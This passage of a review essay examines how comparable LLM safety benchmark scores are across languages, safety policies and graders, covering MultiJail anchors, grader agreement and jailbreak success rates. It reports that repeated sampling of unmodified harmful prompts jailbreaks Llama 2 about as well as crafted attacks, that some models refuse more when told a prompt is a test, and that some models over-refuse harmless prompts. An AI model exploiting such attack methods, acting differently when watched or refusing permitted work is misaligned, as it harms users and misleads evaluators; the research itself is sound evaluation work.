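Zhang and colleagues found no anchors when they used iterative purification, the standard method. A prompt might keep its difficulty in Thai but not in Korean, and no prompt of moderate difficulty qualified as an anchor in all nine languages. When they also allowed prompts that nearly all configurations passed or nearly all failed, they found some anchors, but these covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the estimates of γ and τ were almost impossible to separate.

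They settled for approximate anchors. For each prompt of moderate difficulty, they calculated Lord's chi-square between English and every other language, averaged the results and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. For these prompts, they used a prior that kept τ very close to zero, rather than fixing it at exactly zero. For the other 275, they used a prior that pulls most gaps towards zero but lets a few stay large. This assumes that most prompts barely change in translation.

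A separate check by logistic regression found that the anchors too had non-uniform DIF, in an average of three of the nine languages. The candidates that the team rejected had it in an average of 5.6 languages, so the anchors are more stable than the alternatives but far from invariant.

The team also tested the selection on simulated data, where they knew which prompts were biased. The table shows the share of biased prompts among the 40 chosen anchors:

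| Biased prompts in the benchmark | Random choice | Bias in both directions equally | Bias resembling the real estimates | All bias in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 24–25% | 0.9% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 27% | 60% |

The method works very well when equal numbers of prompts become harder and easier. But if half the prompts become harder and none become easier, it does worse than picking anchors at random, because it wrongly counts the shift those prompts share as a property of the language.

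The seemingly reassuring result in the column based on the real estimates is partly circular, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same anchors to estimate that 59% of the gaps are positive and 41% negative. Suppose half the prompts were 0.46 units harder, the size used in the simulation, and 60% of the anchors came from that half. The anchors would be about 0.28 units too hard on average, so the biased prompts would appear only 0.18 units harder and the unbiased ones 0.28 units easier. A completely one-sided bias would then look like an even split between positive and negative gaps, which is close to the split the study found.

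### Some models are least safe in English

Contrary to the 2023 results, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations from xAI, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models more often followed the older pattern and gave the most unsafe responses in Swahili or Javanese. Across all Grok configurations, 22% of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 15% in Javanese and Swahili and 12% in Bengali. The gap was wider for Grok versions that answered without a separate reasoning step, with 35% unsafe responses in English and 19% in Bengali.

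This finding doesn't depend on the anchors, because it also appears in the raw rates. When Zhang and colleagues used each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English. But counting configurations exaggerates the evidence, since the 16 Grok configurations are four models at different settings. With one configuration per model, six of 16 models were least safe in English.

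A model might seem safer in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. To check this, the team had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs that Grok hadn't understood, such as asking for a translation. It found them in about 2% of responses in the three low-resource languages, and in 4% in Javanese. With these responses excluded, Grok's rate of unsafe responses was still 6 to 10 percentage points higher in English. Even if all of the excluded Javanese responses had counted as unsafe, the rate in Javanese would have risen only to about 19.5%, still below the English rate.

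The check can't catch every misunderstanding. Its instructions counted any refusal as a genuine response, so a model that recognized only an alarming word and refused because of it would pass. The team also read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that were least safe in English. The English response typically gave detailed help, while the response in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

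GPT models often looked less safe outside English, while other model families looked safer on the same prompts. If translation had softened the prompts, every family should have looked safer, so softening can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 53 of the configurations on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, and again 22 were least safe in English. They describe both benchmarks as written in English, but Wang and colleagues, who built XSafety, took most of its prompts from a Chinese source. Its English version is therefore largely a translation. This makes the result better evidence than Zhang and colleagues claim, since the prompts' original language can't by itself explain why those configurations failed most often in English.

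The replication gives weaker evidence about which models are affected. On XSafety, the 22 configurations included eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT than on MultiJail. Each configuration also answered each XSafety prompt only once. A single answer is less reliable in low-resource languages, where the same MultiJail prompt more often drew both safe and unsafe responses over ten tries. There is strong evidence that some models are less safe in English than in other languages, but a list of those models may not carry over to another benchmark.

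Open-weight models, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, also differ in whether they refuse more in English or in another language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gives refusal rates for harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. When a cue suggested ordinary use, Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 72% of the prompts in English and 93% in Kannada, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B refused 81% in English and 64% in Kannada. When the prompt explicitly stated that it was a test, both models refused more in every language and the gaps between languages shrank. Qwen3's gap between English and Kannada fell from 17 percentage points to about 3. A benchmark that models recognize as a test may therefore understate how much their behaviour varies between languages.

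In *AfriGuard* (2026), models still refused few unsafe prompts in most African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions, and refused more of the same prompts in English. Part of this gap may come from the grader, because a second refusal detector that could read longer inputs found more refusals in the African languages than the first did.

More refusals in a language also don't prove better judgement about harm, since MultiJail can't detect over-refusal. Tests with harmless prompts show that over-refusal matters for some models. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a small model from Mistral refused 62% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Grok's results in Bengali could reflect better recognition of harm or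 more caution in general, and only a matched set of harmless requests could show which.

### Prompts that change between languages

Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of prompts whose prompt-specific gap, τ, was larger than the size of the language's overall difficulty, γ. The share was highest in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Both τ and γ depend on the anchors, so these percentages are only as reliable as the anchors. The threshold for counting a prompt also differs between languages, because γ differs.

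The average size of τ, ignoring its sign, avoids the second problem. Javanese still has the largest average gap, at 0.89, but Swahili's is 0.60, sixth of the nine languages and well below Korean's 0.78. Unlike the percentages, this average includes prompts that became easier, so the two results may not conflict. Javanese stands out on both measures, but the evidence that Swahili stands out depends on the chosen threshold.

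The individual gaps are stable when the analysis is repeated in the same way, with estimates from two halves of the data correlating at 0.90. Changing the reference language had a much larger effect. Each reference language produces its own list of the 100 largest gaps, and two lists typically shared about 55 entries (an average overlap of 0.38, measured as shared entries divided by distinct entries). They would share about four by chance, so the lists contain real information, but a team using one to decide which prompts to repair would get a substantially different list if it switched the reference language to Thai.

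This is partly because τ compares every other language with English, the reference language, so anything unusual about the English version of a prompt appears as a gap in all nine. The request for help hot-wiring a car may be an example. It accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, in languages as different as Swahili, Korean and Italian.

The hot-wiring prompt also affects the paper's claim that the largest gaps cluster in physical kinds of harm, especially theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 that involve theft have an average τ of 4.0, the highest of any category. Without the seven for hot-wiring, that average falls to about 2.1, close to the figure for conspiracy theories. The claim has better support for weapons, which account for 16 of the gaps and average 2.7. On XSafety, the largest gaps were in unsafe instructions and goal hijacking, categories defined by how a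 prompt is meant to steer the model rather than by physical harm.

### Mistranslation and cultural mismatch

The six severe mistranslations come from only four English prompts. Besides turning hot-wiring into warming a car, the Bengali version replaced illegal drugs with medicine and changed an attack with nuclear weapons into letting a country build them. The Chinese version turned a request about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it. All six were among the 50 largest gaps in the three languages that native speakers rated, where about two poor translations would be expected by chance.

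Across the whole benchmark, however, automatic translation-quality scores correlated with τ at only about −0.10, which is how Zhang and colleagues get their figure of 1% of the variation. The native speakers' ratings correlated even more weakly (−0.01). Poor translations had larger gaps on average (0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones), but there were too few of them to explain most of the variation.

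The 1% figure is less certain for Swahili and Javanese, the languages that matter most, because native speakers didn't rate those prompts. The study relies instead on automatic measures, whose scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. Measures that capture translation quality this poorly will usually understate its effect. Obvious mistranslation doesn't explain most gaps in the three rated languages, but the data can't rule out a larger role in Javanese.

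A perfectly translated prompt can also lose its meaning for readers elsewhere. The native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but very large gaps, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One asked for a politician's Social Security number, an American identifier with no exact equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the translated request also seemed less threatening or specific, or differed in formality. The study reports no comparison group of well-translated prompts with small gaps, so it can't show that such mismatches are more common where gaps are large. Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible contributing factor.

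### Does the grader work equally well in every language?

If a grader misses more unsafe responses in Javanese than in English, models will look safer in Javanese. Two people checked GPT-5.2's grades on 30 responses in each language. Zhang and colleagues report each person's agreement with GPT-5.2 as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For one person, kappa was 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, 0.92 in English, 0.61 in Bengali, 0.60 in Javanese and 0.56 in Chinese. For the other, it ranged from 0.71 in Thai to 1.00 in four languages, including English.

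These differences are hard to interpret because the samples are small. If four of 30 responses are unsafe and the grader misses two of them, kappa falls to 0.63. The perfect agreement in Swahili is also weaker evidence than it seems, because native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the checks in other languages relied on Google Translate. A mistake in the machine translation could mislead the evaluator without lowering the agreement.

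A larger comparison suggests that agreement between graders differs moderately across languages. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 945 responses in each language. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several graders, was 0.66 in Javanese, 0.68 in Bengali, 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean. Disagreement between the graders was only weakly correlated with the size of a prompt's gap (about 0.10), so unreliable grading explains little of τ as a whole. It is a more serious concern for the largest gaps, where the graders disagreed on 18% of pass-or-fail labels, compared with 10% elsewhere.

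Agreement between graders also depends on what they are judging. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports fairly high and stable agreement across languages on whether a response to a violent prompt is a refusal, but weak agreement on whether the response is culturally sensitive. A benchmark like MultiJail, which mostly rewards refusals, is therefore relatively easy to grade.

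Many studies that use language models as graders don't report enough information to check how accurate the grades are in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of such graders, describes one study that reported a correlation of 0.95 with human experts, but only for two languages combined. Another study, on Arabic, relied on an agreement figure from an English benchmark and didn't compare any of its Arabic grades with human ones.

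*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government safety institutes and public offices from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere tested models in ten languages and compared a language-model grader with human evaluators. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts and two open-weight models, and Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili responses. Human grades in every language would let researchers estimate the grader's error rates in each language and correct the scores, which agreement between language models alone can't do.

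### Shifting items in tests of capability

The same problem occurs in tests with clear right answers, where disputes about what counts as harmful don't arise. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested about 100 open-weight models on two translated benchmarks. They used MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

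They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages as anchors, then tested the remaining items for DIF against English. On average, 48% of the tested items on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU shifted significantly in difficulty. If none of the anchors had DIF, that would be about 36% and 24% of the full benchmarks. For a model of matching ability, the shifts in the flagged items changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

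On Global MMLU, Swahili had the highest rate (69%) and Spanish the lowest (21%). On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu shared the highest rate (63%). Like the MultiJail results, these figures depend on anchors chosen for their stability, so a shift common to all the anchors would go unnoticed. But the difference between Swahili and Spanish is large and fits the idea that items change more in languages further from English.

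The paper's conclusion about subjects is less convincing. It recommends treating science and mathematics questions as more stable across languages because their difficulty rankings agree better. Yet in its own DIF results, science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions had the highest share of shifted items, at 45%, and humanities questions had the lowest, at 24%. When difficulties are spread widely, rankings can stay similar even if many items shift, so similar rankings do not by themselves show that the items are invariant.

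An item's difficulty carried over between languages better than its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.1 for discrimination. Discriminations estimated from two halves of the models in the same language correlated at about 0.6 on MGSM, so measurement noise doesn't explain the low figure. An item that separates models well in English may therefore do so poorly in Swahili. When Dhar and colleagues used one language to choose half of Global MMLU's items for a shorter test, the test ranked models in another language better if they chose items by difficulty alone (a correlation of 0.88 with the full ranking) than if they also considered discrimination (0.78).

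This result raises a problem for the MultiJail study, whose equation gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language. Suppose a prompt has difficulty β = 0 in both English and Thai, but its discrimination is 1.5 in English and 0.5 in Thai. A model at θ = 2 gives a safe response 95% of the time in English and 73% in Thai. With discrimination fixed at 1.5 in both languages, τ has to be about 1.3 to reproduce the Thai figure, although the difficulty is the same. The logistic regression check on MultiJail found non-uniform DIF in many prompts, so some of the published gaps probably mix changes in difficulty with changes in discrimination.

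The percentages for capability tests shouldn't be applied to safety benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which may have trouble understanding Swahili or Telugu at all. Larger models may show fewer shifts. A model also has to understand every detail of a mathematics problem to solve it, but may correctly refuse a harmful request after understanding only its general purpose.

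### How far do scores move when the language stays the same?

Translating a prompt changes its wording and length as well as its language. To separate these effects, *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) used a baseline that measured how far scores moved when the English items were reworded and scored again.

The study measured social bias in ten open-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Its 362 English items came mostly from StereoSet and BBQ, two established tests. Each item offers a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The score depends on which continuation the model finds more likely:

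score = e^s / (e^s + e^c)

Here s is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the stereotyped continuation, and c is the same average for the counter-stereotyped continuation. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model favours the stereotype.

Google Translate produced versions in seven other languages. The average score was 0.536 in English, and every model scored lower in every other language. The average drop ranged from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. Someone comparing the averages might conclude that models are less biased in Hindi than in English.

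As a baseline, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, which moved the average score by about 0.008, as much as the whole drop in Spanish. In a test on individual items, scores in Hindi, Swahili and Korean dropped clearly further than scores on the reworded English. Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable difference. The reliable drops came mainly from StereoSet. With about 360 items, the method detected an artificial shift of 0.04 in 70% of trials but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%, so a small change in Spanish could have gone undetected.

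The item-by-item results undermine the conclusion that the models are less biased. If a model's preferences were the same in Hindi but weaker, its scores should move towards 0.5 and stay in roughly the same order. But an item's English score correlated with its translated score at only 0.23, compared with 0.48 for rewordings in English. In most languages, the scores were also about as far from 0.5 as in English, or farther. Hindi scores were closer to 0.5, but only because the longer Hindi continuations diluted the effect of a single differing word. The average fell because the English pattern of preferences had partly disappeared, with many items switching direction or becoming neutral.

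Unreliable measurement in the other languages could produce the same result, so Kumar also reworded items within Hindi and Spanish. Scores on the original and reworded items correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. High correlations were easier to achieve because the rewordings stayed close to the original and kept the words that distinguish the two continuations. The correlations still show that the Hindi and Spanish scores are not just noise.

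Translation errors were not the main cause either. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations. For these translations, the average drop beyond the effect of rewording was 0.018, compared with 0.020 for all translations, and the correlation with English rose only to 0.27. No native speaker checked the translations, so subtler changes in meaning may remain. The results don't show whether the models hold different associations in each language or whether even a faithful translation changes what an item tests.

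It studies the likelihood of sentences, not refusals, so its figure of 0.008 has no direct equivalent on MultiJail. But the method would transfer easily. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times, which measures randomness in the responses but not sensitivity to wording. If someone reworded the 315 English prompts and treated the result as an eleventh language, it would have its own γ and τ in the equation. Any gap between the two English versions would then be evidence of sensitivity to wording, and only the amount by which the gaps for Javanese or Swahili exceeded it would need an explanation specific to those languages.

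## Do scores stay comparable when the safety policy or the grader changes?

A change of safety policy can make refusal the wrong response to a prompt even if its wording stays the same, as in the earlier example of campaign material. Translating a harmful prompt can make it harder or easier to refuse, but refusal is still the correct response.

Several sets of rules can apply to one response, and they may conflict. The rules developers publish for their models also need interpreting. OpenAI's policy once forbade campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", and one set of test prompts asked whether the model could generate materials based on the interests of demographic groups. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for details, apparently for a marketing campaign. Counting that reply as a violation would treat the model's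 statement that it can produce such materials as if it had produced them. OpenAI has revised its policy several times since, so the answer key for such a prompt needs a date.

Operators, the companies that build products on a model, add their own instructions in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) includes test prompts for five such sets of instructions. One set, for a games studio, allows fights with blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. Another, for a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcohol, so a model asked for a story about someone opening a bar should write about one that serves juice and coffee. Models don't always follow such instructions. A public prosecutor's instructions allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims, but Llama 3.1 8B refused to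 suggest why a group of victims were all male students of colour.

Laws seldom specify how a model should respond to a prompt. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but permits them if their providers meet certain duties. So a bank doesn't break the law merely by using a model to help assess a loan applicant.

A published score depends on the rules in the grader's prompt. For their multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the grader and gave it a one-paragraph policy that prohibited, among many other things, unqualified medical, legal or financial advice for high-stakes decisions. They applied this policy to models from five companies regardless of each company's own policy, so a model could fail even if it fully followed its developer's rules.

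### How a reversed answer key changes a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts. A strict policy requires a refusal on all of them. A permissive policy requires a refusal on 70 and an answer on the other 30. Two models respond as follows, and a perfect grader scores the same responses under each policy:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the 70 prompts that both policies forbid | 70 | 66 |
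| Refusals on the 30 contested prompts | 25 | 5 |
| Score under the strict policy | 95 | 71 |
| Score under the permissive policy | 75 | 91 |

Under the permissive policy, A scores 75 points (70 for refusing and 5 for answering) and B scores 91 (66 for refusing and 25 for answering). The ranking reverses even though neither model's responses have changed. At the same refusal rates, B would lead under this policy whenever contested prompts made up more than about 8% of the benchmark.

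The ranking still reverses when the score gives credit for helpfulness. *Controllable Safety Alignment* proposes multiplying each response's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the response follows the policy and by −1 if it doesn't, so a refusal scores 0. If every answer is fully helpful, A leads B by −5 to −29 under the strict policy, but B leads A by 21 to 5 under the permissive one.

In IRT terms, a reversed key changes the sign of an item's discrimination. Let θ be readiness to refuse, and suppose that every response is either a refusal or an answer. Under the strict policy, the chance of passing a contested item is σ(a(θ − b)). Under the permissive policy, a model passes by not refusing, so the chance is

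1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(−a(θ − b))

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model at θ = 1 passes 82% of the time under the strict policy and 18% under the permissive one. For a model at θ = −1, the figures are reversed. No change in the difficulty b can produce this pattern. The pattern is an extreme case of non-uniform DIF, which a Mantel–Haenszel test can miss.

Only the 70 shared prompts can serve as anchors. On these, A refuses four prompts that B answers, and B refuses none that A answers. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. The only safety comparison that remains valid when the policy changes is therefore too weak to show a difference between the models. Their large difference, 25 refusals against 5, is on prompts where the right response depends on the policy. Benchmark developers can report that difference as a refusal rate, but they shouldn't use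 it to call either model safer.

### When do two attack success rates estimate the same thing?

Chouldechova and colleagues give a general account of why scores can stop being comparable. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, researchers must specify which responses count as undesirable, which harmful goals attackers have and how often they have each one, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows. The first of their two conditions for a sound comparison is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities are worth comparing.

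A safety policy specifies which responses are undesirable, so scores under two policies estimate different probabilities. Comparing those scores can't coherently show which model is safer, however good the grader is. If only the grader changes, the scores estimate the same probability, but at least one grader may be measuring it badly.

Coherence can also fail under a single policy, as in the comparison of one response with the best of 392 described earlier. The study that made that comparison had concluded that certain sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models, with 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. But the share of prompts with at least one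 success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

The two rates diverge because higher temperatures spread the chance of success over more prompts. Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to one prompt 40% of the time and never to another. Averaged over the two prompts, a single try succeeds 20% of the time, and 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on the first prompt but not the second, so the reported rate is 50%. If the chance is instead 20% on each prompt, the average for a single try is still 20%, but 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on both, and the reported rate doubles to 100%.

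Sending the same prompt repeatedly can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% of the prompts drew at least one response that the grader counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries per prompt, reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but researchers should credit a new jailbreak's design only if it beats repetition.

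Chouldechova and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between types of harm. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts, so a model may face much harder prompts on hate speech than on adult content. A higher failure rate on hate speech may then reflect the prompts rather than the model. The same objection applies when two policies cover different types of harm.

### Studies that vary the policy

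A model's score on *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark built from laws and company rules, can depend on which law or policy is used to choose the risk categories. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Zeng, Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, then examined the results for the categories in a particular law or policy. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of prompts in most of the 31 categories covered by Anthropic's own policy, but they refused an average of about 71% across the 11 categories that the benchmark maps to the two highest risk levels of the EU AI Act.

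These figures describe the same models on different mixtures of prompts. Advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law, where the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of prompts, is one of 11 categories for the EU and one of 31 for Anthropic. Zeng and colleagues also found that Claude adhered more closely to Anthropic's policy than GPT models did to OpenAI's. It may be fair to ask how well each company's models follow its own policy, but the two lists of categories aren't equally hard, so this result doesn't show which company's models are safer.

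AIR-Bench grades responses the same way whatever the policy. A refusal earns full marks in every category, and detailed help with the task earns zero even if the model adds an ethical warning. When OpenAI removed its rule on military uses in January 2024, those prompts dropped out of the score for its new policy, and answering them earned no credit. A model that refused everything would score 100% under every law and every company's rules. Yu and colleagues credit the benchmark with making clear whose values define harm. But it measures how much models refuse within the areas a policy mentions, which is a poor guide to compliance where the policy permits a careful answer.

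Zeng and colleagues interpret low refusal rates on military prompts in newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo as reflecting OpenAI's new policy. But one of those versions dates from November 2023, two months before the policy changed, so the model's behaviour can't simply have followed the published policy.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for moderators, models that label content as safe or unsafe, in which some correct labels change with the policy. Human annotators, helped by a language model, placed 4,000 prompts and responses on a five-level scale from benign to extreme. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate policy also allows low-severity items, and the loose policy allows moderate-severity items as well. Half the items are benign and the other four levels are equally common, so a quarter of the correct labels reverse between the strict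 and loose policies.

Moderators' F1 scores varied with the policy. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, although Ding and colleagues had adjusted its threshold for each policy. GPT-5, which received written rules for each policy, scored more than 8% lower on its worst policy than on its best. These drops overstate how poorly the moderators adapt to a change of policy, because F1 depends on how common unsafe items are, and their share falls from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one. If a moderator caught 85% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones under both policies, its F1 would fall from 0.85 to 0.74 even though it distinguished safe from unsafe items equally well.

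Real policies also contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with 3,000 written policies and asked 15 systems to list every rule that each conversation broke. In one conversation, a chatbot breaks a rule by giving advice on using a named person's social media posts without saying that it isn't legal advice. The user's urgent deadline triggers an exception that waives the rule, but the chatbot breaks a condition attached to that exception. GPT-5.5, the best system, produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

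Requiring an exact list makes the total scores lower than the accuracy of the individual judgements. The policies average about 20 rules, and a system that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right 54% of the time. The steep fall in scores from one level to the next is better evidence than the low totals that interacting and unfamiliar rules cause errors.

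Work on images has similar findings. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that models often detect risky content but don't consistently revise their decision when a different policy governs the same image, and that larger models do better but don't close the gap. Both it and *SingGuard* (2026) use pairs of policies that give one example different labels. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a guardrail on one policy and tests it on others with different categories. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) covers requests to which several of an organization's policies apply, so the correct response may supply some information and withhold the rest. A score that records only whether the model refused or answered can't represent such a partial response.

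### A test of invariance across policies

These studies test how well systems apply the policy they receive, or how often models refuse in the areas it covers. None estimates models' abilities under two policies and checks which items keep their difficulty, so formal evidence on invariance across policies is missing. Part of the data for such a test already exists. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their IRT model to the results of 82 models on all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, but they used only one answer key.

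In a proper test, people who know both policies would independently mark whether each prompt should be refused or answered under each policy, then discard any prompts they disagreed on. Every model would then receive each remaining prompt three times, once with the strict policy in its system prompt, once with the permissive policy, and once with a reworded version of the strict policy. The reworded version would show how much responses change when only the phrasing changes, as the reworded English items did in the study of translated bias tests.

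The graders would not see the policy and would record only whether the model refused, helped in part or helped fully. A lookup table would convert that into a pass or a fail. Researchers would fit the item response theory (IRT) model to refusals instead of passes, which keeps the discriminations positive on contested prompts. They would then test for differential item functioning (DIF) in the prompts that have the same key under both policies, and keep as anchors those that shifted no more than they did when reworded.

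Such a test can use identical prompts for different policies, but not for different languages. So if all the models refuse fewer of the shared prompts after reading the permissive policy, they have become less strict about requests that are still forbidden. The contested prompts would measure whether a model changes its behaviour when the policy changes. If models A and B gave the same responses under both policies, neither would show this ability, even with scores as high as 95 and 91.

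### Does the grader respond to the rules or to their wording?

Hiding the policy from the graders matters because the policy's wording can affect their verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language-model graders the same records of AI agents' actions and varied only the written policy. Some versions were stricter or more lenient. Others kept the meaning but changed the sentence structure, vocabulary or position of the exceptions, and three annotators had to agree that each of these versions was equivalent to the original.

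The table shows how often verdicts changed. They changed more often after equivalent rewording than when the grader received the same prompt again.

| Grader | Same prompt again | Equivalent rewording (excess) | Exceptions moved to the front (excess) | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
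| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |

In tests by Weng and colleagues, graders reacted more strongly to real changes of policy than to rewording, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the two reactions are comparable in strength. Moving from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe. The largest excess for any equivalent rewording was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentence structure changed. Wording did have a detectable effect on three of the four smaller graders, and on all four when the analysis covered only clear-cut cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model tested, showed no excess.

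The last column shows a bigger problem for comparing scores. The same loosening of the policy would lower the measured failure rate on these cases by about 70 points with DeepSeek as the grader and 32 points with Claude Haiku. A developer also cannot certify a grader once and reuse it for every policy, because among the four smaller graders, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under one base policy and the most affected under another.

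### What happens when the grader changes

In the multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues used two other language models to regrade 3,150 responses from each of three models. The failure rates under GPT-5.2 differ slightly between the two comparisons.

| Model | GPT-5.2, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2, then Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.82% → 32.65% | 28.09% → 27.03% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.60% → 9.74% | 6.45% → 7.77% |
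| DeepSeek's chat model | 2.84% → 3.60% | 2.79% → 1.95% |

Changing the grader never changes the order of the models, and the paper calls the shifts in their scores small. But the shifts are uneven, so the ratio between two models' failure rates depends partly on the grader. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Claude raises GPT-4o mini's failure rate by almost half and DeepSeek's by about a quarter. GPT-4o mini fails 2.3 times as often as DeepSeek with GPT-5.2 as the grader, 2.7 times as often with Claude and 4 times as often with Gemini.

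Both alternative graders scored GPT-4o mini, the only OpenAI model of the three, more harshly than GPT-5.2 did, while Gemini scored the other two more leniently than GPT-5.2 did. This could mean that GPT-5.2 grades models from its own family more leniently, but one OpenAI model is too little evidence to establish that.

Changing the grader can also reverse how two models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded the attacks, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

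Determining which grader is right requires human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published grading methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the methods ran on the same language model, so the differences between them come mainly from their definitions and procedures. JailbreakRadar can count a response as a success if it offers any of the requested information, or even shows willingness to provide it, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. The choice of grader therefore also determines whether partial help counts as a success.

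JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, did best on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, came second on both. JADES's creators built the first set, which might have favoured their method, but JailMeter's creators built the second. Both sets are in English, and the responses come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

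A grader can mislabel many responses and still report a success rate close to the true one. In the set of 330 responses, people counted 73 successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader found 55 of these, missed 18 and wrongly flagged 30 failed attacks. It would report a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, despite mislabelling about one response in seven. The missed attacks and false flags largely cancel in this total, but they may not for another model. They also don't cancel in an analysis of single items, where a mislabelled response can look like DIF.

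Researchers can correct a failure rate if they know the grader's error rates for that model. Rearranging the formula for the expected attack success rate (ASR) gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example of two equally safe systems, the grader flagged 46% of responses from the first and 60% from the second. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second, which removes the false gap.

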